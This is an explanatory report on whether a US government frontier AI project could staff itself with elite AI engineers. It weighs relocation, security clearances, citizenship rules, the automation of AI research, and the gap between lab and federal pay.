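# Competition between governments and firms for elite AI engineers, and the effect of relocation requirements on recruitment

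## Why a government AI project would have a staffing problem

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Since 2024, several American authors have argued that the US government should take over or closely direct this work, or have predicted that it will. Some of them want the work done at isolated sites, either far from large cities or closed to normal contact with the outside. A government project would need elite AI engineers, the small number of researchers and engineers with hands-on experience building such models. The labs already employ these people and pay them very well.

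In May 2025, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* examined what an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, would require in practice. It said the staffing rules of the 1940s might not work now, because the government would be competing for engineers with rich American and Chinese companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball predicted in the article that top engineers told to "go live in rural North Dakota" will "go work at a startup" instead.

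AI Frontiers described Dean Ball as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He spent part of 2025 as a senior adviser on AI at the White House science office, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI Emerging Tech Advisor*. He played a key role there in drafting President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank he joined that August. The following summer he announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6, 2026, to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures, in a statement published in Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* He planned to remain a nonresident senior fellow at the think tank, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Hires Former Trump Adviser Dean Ball For AI Role* (2026).

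The forecaster now works for one of the firms that a government would have to compete with for engineers, but he made the forecast before taking that job.

Ball knows both Washington and the AI industry, so his forecast is worth taking seriously, but it is still a guess. The quotation comes with no survey of engineers or failed recruitment drive to support it, and Ball did not specify the pay, the length of stay or the national emergency, if any, that he had in mind.

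### What a government AI project could be

A government AI project is a state-run or state-directed effort to develop the most capable AI, not just to buy AI products for government use. The term doesn't specify a project's legal form, which matters for staffing because it determines who employs the engineers.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written at Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, describes a range of ways the government could be involved. It could nationalise the labs, contract them to support government research, or stay at arm's length and influence them with money or infrastructure. In "IV. The Project", a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described something in between, a joint venture of the AI labs, the big cloud computing companies and the government that would be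 private on paper and "functionally a project of the national security state".

A state-run laboratory would have to hire its own engineers, who would resign from their current jobs, forfeit any unvested shares, and come under public pay rules. This is the hardest version of a government AI project to staff, and it seems to be the one most people picture when they hear "Manhattan Project".

A consortium could employ engineers itself, or its member companies could keep employing them and lend them to it. The choice would matter a good deal to the engineers. Under a contract, the government buys the work from a company, and the engineers keep their employer, pay and colleagues.

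But the government can require a contractor's staff to work in a particular place and to hold security clearances, which allow people to handle classified information after a background investigation. Contracting therefore removes much of the pay problem but not the relocation problem. Conversely, a government laboratory in San Francisco could still lose candidates over salary.

### What the main proposals assume about staff

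Aschenbrenner made the most specific prediction, that by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 a government project would be under way and its core research team of "a few hundred researchers" would move to a secure location. They would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, have less freedom to leave, and work in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a sealed room or building for highly classified work. His main argument was that no private company could protect the most advanced models without the government's help if China made stealing them its top intelligence priority.

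Aschenbrenner did not think the researchers would refuse to go. He conceded that the site would lack the comforts of their present lives, but argued that San Francisco already works like a college town for AI researchers and that the same small circle would reassemble elsewhere. He also appealed to duty, and signed off with "See you in the desert, friends."

Ball's engineers can turn the government down because they have a good outside option, meaning the best job they could have instead. Aschenbrenner's scenario would weaken that option, because the leading labs "voluntarily" merge into the national effort. An engineer who wanted to keep building the most capable models would then have nowhere else to do it, at least in the United States, and most of the colleagues worth working with would be in the desert too. Engineers could still join a startup, but it would build products on someone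 else's models. How much that would matter depends on whether they care about working on the most capable models or just about the salary and the city, and Aschenbrenner's only evidence is his own acquaintance with them. His scenario also assumes that officials and scientists agree that the stakes are enormous. An engineer who did not share that view would find the offer much less attractive.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked for authority for the executive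 branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the top priority level in defence procurement, for the things that AI development needs.

The recommendation does not cover staff or sites, but its reliance on contracts suggests that the engineers would stay on company payrolls. The DX rating would give the government priority for chips and electrical transformers, but it would not help with recruitment because it gives nobody a claim on an engineer's labour.

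Ball noticed the gap at the time. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he asked who would lead such a project, whether the top companies would merge, who would choose between their rival technical approaches, and whether their many non-citizen employees could take part. He found none of them in a report of nearly 800 pages. His remark about North Dakota six months later was part of the same complaint, that the people calling for a Manhattan Project had not worked out how to run one. The Commission moved on to other priorities. Its 2025 list of recommendations opened with a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

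Over 12 months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day. They thought the field moves too fast and requires quick, confident commitments of people and money that departments are not equipped to make. Harris and Harris chose whom to interview and published no count of the answers, so their findings are not poll results. Still, these doubts came from people with security backgrounds, who might have been expected to have more faith in the state.

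The Harrises concluded that the project would have to be a public-private partnership. The government would supervise it at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while the labs supplied the technical expertise. Cost was another reason for a partnership. The Harrises put the large cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, almost a fifth of US federal discretionary spending, and doubted that the government could pay for everything. The best solution they had heard was to let private investors keep earning returns from some of what the project produced. They had investors in mind, but many engineers also hold shares and would have to give up less under this arrangement.

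Harris and Harris recommended building new facilities far from cities, for research as well as for data centres. They admitted that the remote locations would deter some recruits used to living in downtown San Francisco, but suspected that many of the best would come anyway "rather than be left behind", because these researchers see their work as a calling.

That is the opposite of Ball's forecast, and it has slightly more evidence behind it, since the Harrises had spent years talking to people inside the labs. While they were researching an earlier report, published in March 2024, one researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalisation. But in the 2025 report the Harrises also wrote that most labs had a deep cultural aversion to anything beyond token security measures. Researchers who resent background checks may also object to working at a fenced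 site, and those who favour a national project in private have not yet had to move home for one.

### What the US government has done so far

As of early December 2026, the United States has adopted none of these plans, and no government is known to have staffed a frontier AI project at an isolated site.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the programme that sounds most like a government AI project. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared computing platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data. Researchers are to use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses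 and automate experiments. The department's stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, as McKenzie (2025) reported for the American Institute of Physics.

The order is about using AI for science. Its platform must be able to support large-scale model training, so a later administration could perhaps build on it, but the order does not take over any frontier lab or aim to compete with one. Companies take part through research partnerships and keep their staff, and the order does not require any frontier lab's engineers to move. The people it plans to bring to the national laboratories are fellows, interns and apprentices, who would learn to apply AI to scientific problems.

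The first awards fit that reading. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The number of applications shows that scientists will compete for federal AI money when they can stay where they are, but it provides little evidence about whether an OpenAI engineer would move for a federal job.

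In October 2026 Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force is meant to coordinate federal policy and followed a voluntary accord under which the AI companies would in effect police themselves, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its members is Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have. It has 120 days to recommend what the federal role in AI should be, according to Wasinger and Yang's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026), so its recommendations are due in early 2027.

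That answer could still include a government project. People outside the government disagree about the idea. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a few months after the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, advise the country to spend money now on keeping its options open, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026).

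### The claims inside Ball's prediction

Ball's one sentence depends on several claims, and they can fail separately.

The staffing problem for a government AI project depends partly on the pool of elite AI engineers being small. If many thousands of people could do the work, the project could fill its positions even if most candidates refused. For example, a hypothetical project that needs 300 people would have to persuade 30 percent of a pool of 1,000, but only 6 percent of a pool of 5,000. The number needed may also fall, since Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over most of the lab employees' own work by the time superintelligence arrives.

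Firms can also outbid governments for elite AI engineers. This is a serious obstacle for a state-run laboratory but a much smaller one for a project that leaves engineers on company payrolls.

In his example, Ball also assumes that the work must be done somewhere remote. Security specialists disagree about how many people that would affect. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. If he is right, most of the staff could stay in the cities where they live, and the government would have to find people willing to move only for the remaining jobs.

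The prediction of a staffing problem depends mainly on the claim that isolation deters people. Ball says it does, while Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think enough of the right people would go anyway. Both sides could be right, because most top engineers might refuse to move to North Dakota while a few hundred agreed. Aschenbrenner's project would need only a few hundred, provided they were the ones who knew how to build the models.

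## How many elite AI engineers there are, where they live and how many could be cleared

Nobody licenses elite AI engineers or keeps a register of them, so any count depends on how one defines the group. The most useful definition is people who have worked on the decisions that go into a frontier model, such as which data to train it on, how to predict a far larger model's behavior from small experiments, and how to keep a training run going for months.

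Most software engineers have never had the chance to learn how to manage large training runs, because only a few companies can afford them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained one family of models, reports that the largest run used up to 16,384 graphics processors and stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, almost eight times a day. Software written by Meta's engineers handled nearly all of these stoppages, and only three required significant human intervention. A good engineer from a bank could eventually write such software, but would first have to learn how large runs fail, on machines that are very expensive to leave idle.

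The labs also keep many of their methods secret, so a newcomer cannot learn them by reading. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Engineers who leave a lab still owe it confidentiality, but they take with them a sense of which ideas work and which waste time.

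Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "talent density" in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. He compared a company of 100 excellent people with one of 1,000, of whom 200 were excellent and 800 were random employees of big technology firms. He preferred the smaller company because everyone in it could trust everyone else. Executives have reason to praise their own staff, but if he is right, a government that hired 50 engineers from five different labs would get their experience without getting a working team.

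Outsiders can learn, though. In the same interview Amodei said that Anthropic hired physicists because they learn fast. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caught up with much of the American work by early 2025 with a fairly small staff, many of them young. It may have had help. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on the outputs of an OpenAI model. A government could therefore train some of its own people, but it would need time, experienced engineers to teach them, and a lot of computing power for them to practise on.

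### Counts and guesses

Published guesses at the number of elite AI engineers vary enormously. In May 2025, Reuters reported estimates ranging from a few dozen to about a thousand researchers who could determine whether a company's language models succeed or fail. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that many thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, could do the work.

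Neither figure came with an explanation of how it was calculated. Altman was speaking while Meta was hiring away his researchers, which gave him a reason to say there were plenty more, while the researchers and their recruiters benefit if such people seem scarce. The estimates also cover different groups, since Reuters was describing people who had already shown they could do the work and Altman was including people who could learn it.

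Some real counts exist, but they cover other groups. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists about 200 contributors, including data annotators and business staff. Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) lists more than 3,000. Google credited people more generously and has a far larger organisation, so the gap is weak evidence of how many people each model needed. But the DeepSeek list suggests that a few hundred people can build a strong model. Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of about that size for a government project.

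Company headcounts are more recent. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In 2023, The Information put Anthropic at 300 people and OpenAI at 770. These figures cover all employees, including sales staff and lawyers, so they give only an upper limit on the number of technical staff at each firm.

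At least 82 percent of Anthropic's present staff joined after the end of 2024. Some came from rival labs with experience, but the rivals were hiring too. OpenAI had 749 open positions on August 21, 2026, according to *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) from FirstIn, a site that tracks company job boards. So the industry must have brought in many people from outside and trained them on the job. The pool of people who have worked on at least one frontier model is therefore larger than when Reuters collected its estimates, and still growing, but the number who have led such work through several generations of models can't grow nearly as fast.

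A reasonable estimate is that about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, could lead the main parts of a frontier project, and several thousand more have done useful work on one. These figures are judgements based on author lists, headcounts and executives' remarks, and someone who defined "elite" differently could defend figures several times higher or lower.

### Where they live

Elite AI engineers in the United States are concentrated around San Francisco Bay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an address on Market Street in San Francisco, and OpenAI is also based in the city. Google and Meta have their main campuses less than an hour's drive to the south. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but also has many researchers in California. The labs run smaller research offices in cities such as New York, Seattle, Paris and Zurich.

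Figures for AI jobs in general are easier to find than figures for frontier staff. In 2025 Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally of the Brookings Institution ranked American metropolitan areas by their strength in AI and put only San Francisco and San Jose in the top group. The ten OpenAI positions that had been open longest in August 2026 were also all in San Francisco, according to FirstIn. But ten adverts out of 749 is a poor sample, and some of them had been up for three years, which suggests that OpenAI leaves them open permanently to attract applications.

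Because elite AI engineers are concentrated in a few places, a government project based almost anywhere else would require most of its recruits to move. But there are secure sites within reach of where they live now. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, is about 45 miles east of San Francisco, and thousands of cleared scientists already commute to it. The US government would find it harder to recruit from London, because a British engineer would have to change countries as well as jobs and would face the citizenship rules.

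### How many are American citizens

AI Frontiers warned that background checks might be impossible for a large fraction of the people an AI Manhattan Project would want, since nearly half of top-tier research talent is originally from China "according to some metrics". The metric came from MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo used authors of papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as its sample of the top 20 percent of researchers, and counted each as coming from the country where they earned their first degree.

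That share overstates the problem for an American project because it includes the many researchers who work in China. Among researchers at American institutions, MacroPolo put the Chinese-origin share at 38 percent and the American share at 37 percent. Origin here means the country of a researcher's first degree, and some of those counted as Chinese have since become American citizens. The sample also covers only conference authors, and the labs publish little of their most valuable work.

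There is much less data on the labs' own staff. In July 2025 the investor Deedy Das posted what he said was an anonymous Meta employee's list of the 44 members of Meta's new superintelligence team. By his count, half were from China and three quarters were first-generation immigrants. Harris and Harris wrote that "a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals", but gave no number.

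Visa records don't show how many engineers could be cleared either. The government approved 219 H-1Bs, the main temporary visas for skilled workers, for Anthropic staff between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). That would be only 4 percent of the company's present headcount. But the count leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, who also can't normally get a clearance, and it may include people who have since left or become citizens.

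These sources agree that a very large part of the American pool was born abroad. None of them shows how many are citizens, and the clearance rules depend on citizenship.

Immigration policy could shrink the pool further before any project starts. Anthropic warned investors that restrictions on skilled migrants may "inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for some H-1B petitions in September 2025, although court orders now block it from collecting the money, and has proposed a separate fee of $103,265. Rahman reported that it has also proposed ending the 60 days that foreign workers have to find a new employer after losing a job, which would make it riskier for them to leave a lab for other work. Anthropic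 also listed "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" among its business risks. Engineers who fear such actions by the government are unlikely to want to work for it.

### What a clearance requires

The three main levels of American security clearance are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Work in a SCIF normally requires Top Secret eligibility and separate approval for the compartmented information kept there. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, restricts clearances to US citizens, with a narrow exception for foreigners. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country.

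A citizen's Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information takes six months to more than a year. Investigators check criminal and financial records and may interview friends, neighbours and relatives, and some agencies add a polygraph test. In the meantime the engineer can stay in the old job or do unclassified work, but an engineer who spent a year away from a lab would arrive with out-of-date knowledge.

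Foreign ties can complicate a clearance even for citizens. Harris and Harris pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to mainland China as intelligence sources, including American citizens. An engineer born in Shanghai who has an American passport is legally eligible, but if their parents still live there, investigators will look closely at them. Because each decision depends on the person, nobody can work out a pass rate from national averages.

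Past drug use is another obstacle, and it is more common in Silicon Valley than in most places where the government recruits. Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, even where a state allows it. Agencies weigh past use case by case, and in December 2021 the director of national intelligence told them that earlier recreational marijuana use was relevant but not decisive. The rule may lose the government more candidates by discouraging applications than through refusals, since an engineer with several good offers has little reason to list years of drug use on a government form.

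An interim clearance lets someone start work on the basis of early checks while the full investigation continues. This shortens the wait for citizens with simple histories but doesn't help foreigners. It also often won't get its holder into a SCIF, because the agency that owns the compartmented information decides separately whom to admit. The government could also pay for more investigators, have agencies accept each other's clearances more readily, or ask about fewer years of past drug use. It could clear a reserve of engineers before the project began, while they still worked at the labs.

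The main legal route for foreigners is the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen with rare expertise see specified classified information, up to Secret, for a particular purpose. Under the 1995 order, the information must be releasable to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years. A British or Canadian engineer might well qualify, but both conditions are close to impossible to meet for Chinese nationals, the largest foreign group in the pool.

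A government could avoid much of this by classifying less. Non-citizens build frontier models today without a clearance. A project could keep general research unclassified, vet the staff itself, and require clearances only for people who handle secret data or certain parts of the system. Foreign intelligence services would, however, find it easier to reach the unclassified part.

### A worked example

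The numbers below are an illustration. Every share in the table is an assumption, chosen to show how the filters combine.

| Step | Assumed share remaining | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Elite AI engineers worldwide, excluding China | – | 3,000 |
| Live in the United States | 70% | 2,100 |
| Hold US citizenship | 45% | 945 |
| Could pass a clearance investigation | 80% | 756 |
| Have a clearance within six months | 50% | 378 |

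If a project needed 300 of these engineers, that would be 10 percent of the original 3,000, 40 percent of the 756 who could eventually get a clearance, and 79 percent of the 378 available in the first six months. These percentages don't account for people who would decline because of the pay or the move to the desert.

The citizenship requirement reduces the pool of clearable engineers the most. If 60 percent of the engineers in the United States were citizens, 1,008 could be cleared and the project would need 30 percent of them. If the government instead opened the project to half of the 1,155 non-citizens, and four fifths of those passed the investigation, the pool would grow by 462 people and the project would need 25 percent of it.

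The size of the starting pool matters even more. With 1,000 engineers worldwide and the same shares, only 252 could be cleared, so the project could not fill 300 places even if they all accepted. It would have to train people, settle for a smaller team or relax its rules. The calculation also treats the filters as independent, which they may not be. If the most experienced engineers are more likely to have been in the country long enough to become citizens, more engineers could be cleared than the table suggests.

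### Whether AI will make them less necessary

These calculations assume a fixed number of jobs. But AI now does a growing share of AI research, and a project that needed only 100 people would be much easier to staff than one that needed 300.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

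*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. It also depends heavily on tasks with clear answers, but most research tasks don't have clear answers.

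If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times what it was. Adding people to a research team usually brings diminishing returns, because they get in one another's way and duplicate work. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the pace rises with the square root of the number of staff, a team would need 3.2 times as many people to go 1.8 times as fast. On that assumption, 300 people with today's AI could do what about 970 did before.

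OpenAI's own figures also support the idea that smaller teams could do more. The company announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve.

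Later results from OpenAI show that AI agents are automating some parts of the job before others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, and experience with such runs is part of what sets elite engineers apart. But they failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

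In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than METR's measurements, but it supports the same conclusion.

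A given amount of research probably takes fewer people than it did two years ago, but a government project's rivals would have the same AI tools. If every lab moves twice as fast, a project that uses AI to match the pace of 2025 with a third of the staff will fall behind. To keep up, it would need people as good at directing the AI as those at the labs.

That skill appears to be getting more valuable. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system, and each of those decisions now directs far more work than before. Udinmwen reported that top researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, money that a researcher with poor judgement can waste. Scientists in other fields describe a similar change. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 of them and found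 a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and heavy demand for people to check AI output. AI research may be less affected, since its experiments run on computers and agents can do some of the checking.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets automated AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Yet the company told investors that talent was one of its most important advantages. Its staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months up to September 2026, though much of that hiring was surely for sales, support and data centres. The company also expressed concern in its filing about recruiting researchers, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected to need few of them soon.

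For the next few years, automation will probably reduce the number of elite engineers a government project needs, but each refusal will matter more. Automation helps most with clearances, because investigators can process 100 people faster than 300. It helps least if the few engineers who matter most are foreign nationals or don't want to come. The government would also still depend on the companies, because the best research agents run on the labs' own models. In February 2026, Rahman reported, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift limits on some military uses. A project that lost access to such models in a similar dispute would need more engineers at short notice.

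## What firms pay and what governments can pay

An engineer at a frontier lab earns a salary, sometimes a cash bonus, and equity, meaning shares or options whose value depends on the company's share price. Equity is usually the largest part. The employer promises a block of it at the start and hands it over in instalments, most often over four years, in a process called vesting. Engineers who resign keep what has vested and normally lose the rest.

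An option is a right to buy a share later at today's price. Just before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held options to buy about 1.8 billion shares at an average price of $2.91, according to filings described in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The shares went on sale at $83, so the average option was worth about $80. Employees also held more than 1.1 billion share awards of other kinds. The most common alternative to an option is a restricted stock unit, a promise to hand over a share on a set date. It keeps some value if the share price falls, while an option becomes worthless once the share price drops below the purchase price.

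Anthropic also planned to issue employees Class E stock, which gives them votes on limited matters but no economic rights, so it adds nothing to their pay.

Even without equity, salaries at AI firms can exceed any in the federal civil service. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research posts with salaries of $315,000 to $560,000 a year, and OpenAI advertised similar posts at about $295,000 to $440,000.

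Company averages give a better idea of total compensation. Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation between July and September 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (nearly $1.3 million a year). The average includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, so elite AI engineers probably cost more. At OpenAI, equity pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

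No lab publishes what it pays its elite engineers as a group. Judging from these averages, an experienced elite engineer probably gets between $1 million and $5 million a year, mostly in shares. The lower figure is better supported than the upper one.

The fortunes that Anthropic's early staff made are a poor guide to what a new recruit can expect. Someone who joined after the listing would receive shares at the market price. For those shares to rise as much as the average option had, the company's value would have to grow from $1.5 trillion at its listing to more than $40 trillion.

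### The extreme offers

Meta went far above this range in 2025. *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the company had offered dozens of top researchers packages of seven to nine figures. The New York Times described one package of about $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher. Meta was in an unusual position because its latest model had flopped, its own researchers were leaving, and it wanted to build a new lab within months.

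Even these offers didn't always attract or keep researchers. Goldman reports that a venture capitalist had heard of three candidates whom Meta lost to OpenAI or Anthropic. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left a year later, in September 2026. Packages of that size normally pay out over several years, so the researcher presumably gave up most of the money.

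Other evidence suggests that pay matters a great deal. In January 2026 three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup that had raised about $2 billion, returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quoted a former OpenAI researcher who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The startup could offer shares but could not afford to give many people the high six-figure and seven-figure cash packages available elsewhere. Google and Meta let some researchers turn shares into cash within months.

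Kahn and Goldman thought computing power might have been another reason to leave, because young labs struggle to get enough chips. A government AI project would have the same weakness unless it bought computing power on the scale of the largest labs. If it did, it could offer engineers more computing power than a startup can.

These stories come from an investor's post and a former colleague's account, and both are about people choosing between companies in the same area. They suggest that some recruits will turn down very high pay, but that many will reject an employer that pays far less than its competitors.

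### Why firms bid so high

A frontier lab spends so much on computing that a tiny improvement in efficiency can save enough to pay for an engineer. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

If, for illustration, the company spends the smaller figure evenly over ten years, it spends $41.7 billion a year. An engineer who makes the machines 0.1 percent more productive then saves it $41.7 million a year. If the engineer costs $5 million a year, the company breaks even with an improvement of 0.012 percent.

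How much the lab should pay an engineer depends on how much better that engineer is than the next candidate, not on the full $41.7 million. Suppose the next candidate costs $1 million and would deliver an improvement of 0.09 percent. The better engineer then adds only 0.01 percent, worth about $4.2 million, which just covers the extra $4 million in pay. A lab also can't know in advance who will find the improvement, and rivals may soon learn the same technique.

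Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier described the same effect among chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). They calculated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, but at a large enough company that gain justifies a large difference in pay. Their model assumes that companies can tell who is best, which is probably harder with researchers who work in teams.

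A lab may also gain by taking an engineer away from a competitor. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising.

The leading labs can afford to bid for engineers. Anthropic's $1.7 billion pay bill was about a tenth of its $16.8 billion revenue that quarter, and the company had $131 billion on hand before it went public, according to Mowshowitz.

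A government project with the same computing budget as a firm would gain just as much from a good engineer, but federal pay law takes no account of this. It would be wasteful to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips and then lose the people who could use them best over a few million dollars in pay.

### What the US government may pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each and a supplement for expensive areas. Its ceiling in 2026 is $197,200, the rate for the fourth level of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political appointees. In San Francisco, where the supplement is largest, employees in the top grade reach the ceiling within the first few steps.

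Congress has created many exceptions for scarce skills. The ceilings below are for 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Scheme | Who can get it | Salary ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | Most white-collar staff | $197,200 |
| Senior-level and scientific posts | Senior specialists who don't manage large organisations | $228,000 |
| Critical position pay | Up to 800 posts across the government | $253,100, or more if the president approves in writing |
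| Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Talent Management System | Cybersecurity specialists in the department | $255,800, or $332,100 in limited cases (2021) |
| Special authority for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | A handful of designated scientists and engineers | About $380,000 |
| Senior Biomedical Research Service | Biomedical scientists and experts who assess medical products | $400,000 |

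Only critical position pay could cover a whole research team in any agency. The president could in theory approve salaries of several million dollars under it, and 800 posts would be more than enough for the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner imagined. No president has used it on nearly that scale. Congress would have to provide the money, and an engineer paid $5 million would earn more than twelve times the president's salary of $400,000.

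Managers can add a recruitment bonus of up to 25 percent of salary for each year a new employee agrees to serve, up to four years. But salary and bonuses together cannot exceed $253,100 a year for most staff, which leaves little room for further pay. Agencies also cannot offer shares. Ordinary federal technology jobs pay well below the top of the table, and even the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025, advertised only about $150,000 to $200,000.

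Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, pays technical staff a normal civil-service salary plus a large "technical talent allowance". In 2025 it advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 in total. At the top of that range, the basic salary was £68,770 and the allowance was £76,230, more than half the total.

At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, slightly less than the General Schedule ceiling. The institute can compete with universities and many London technology firms at that salary, but it can't match the leading labs. Its job is also narrower than a government AI project's, because it tests models that companies have already built.

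### A four-year comparison

Suppose a lab offers an experienced engineer a $450,000 salary and $6 million in shares that vest over four years. Both figures are assumptions within the ranges above. The table compares this offer with the most an ordinary federal post could pay, including the largest normal recruitment bonus, and with critical position pay at its usual ceiling. It holds salaries and the share price constant.

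| Over four years | Frontier lab | General Schedule | Critical position pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1,800,000 | $788,800 | $1,012,400 |
| Recruitment bonus | – | $197,200 | – |
| Shares | $6,000,000 | – | – |
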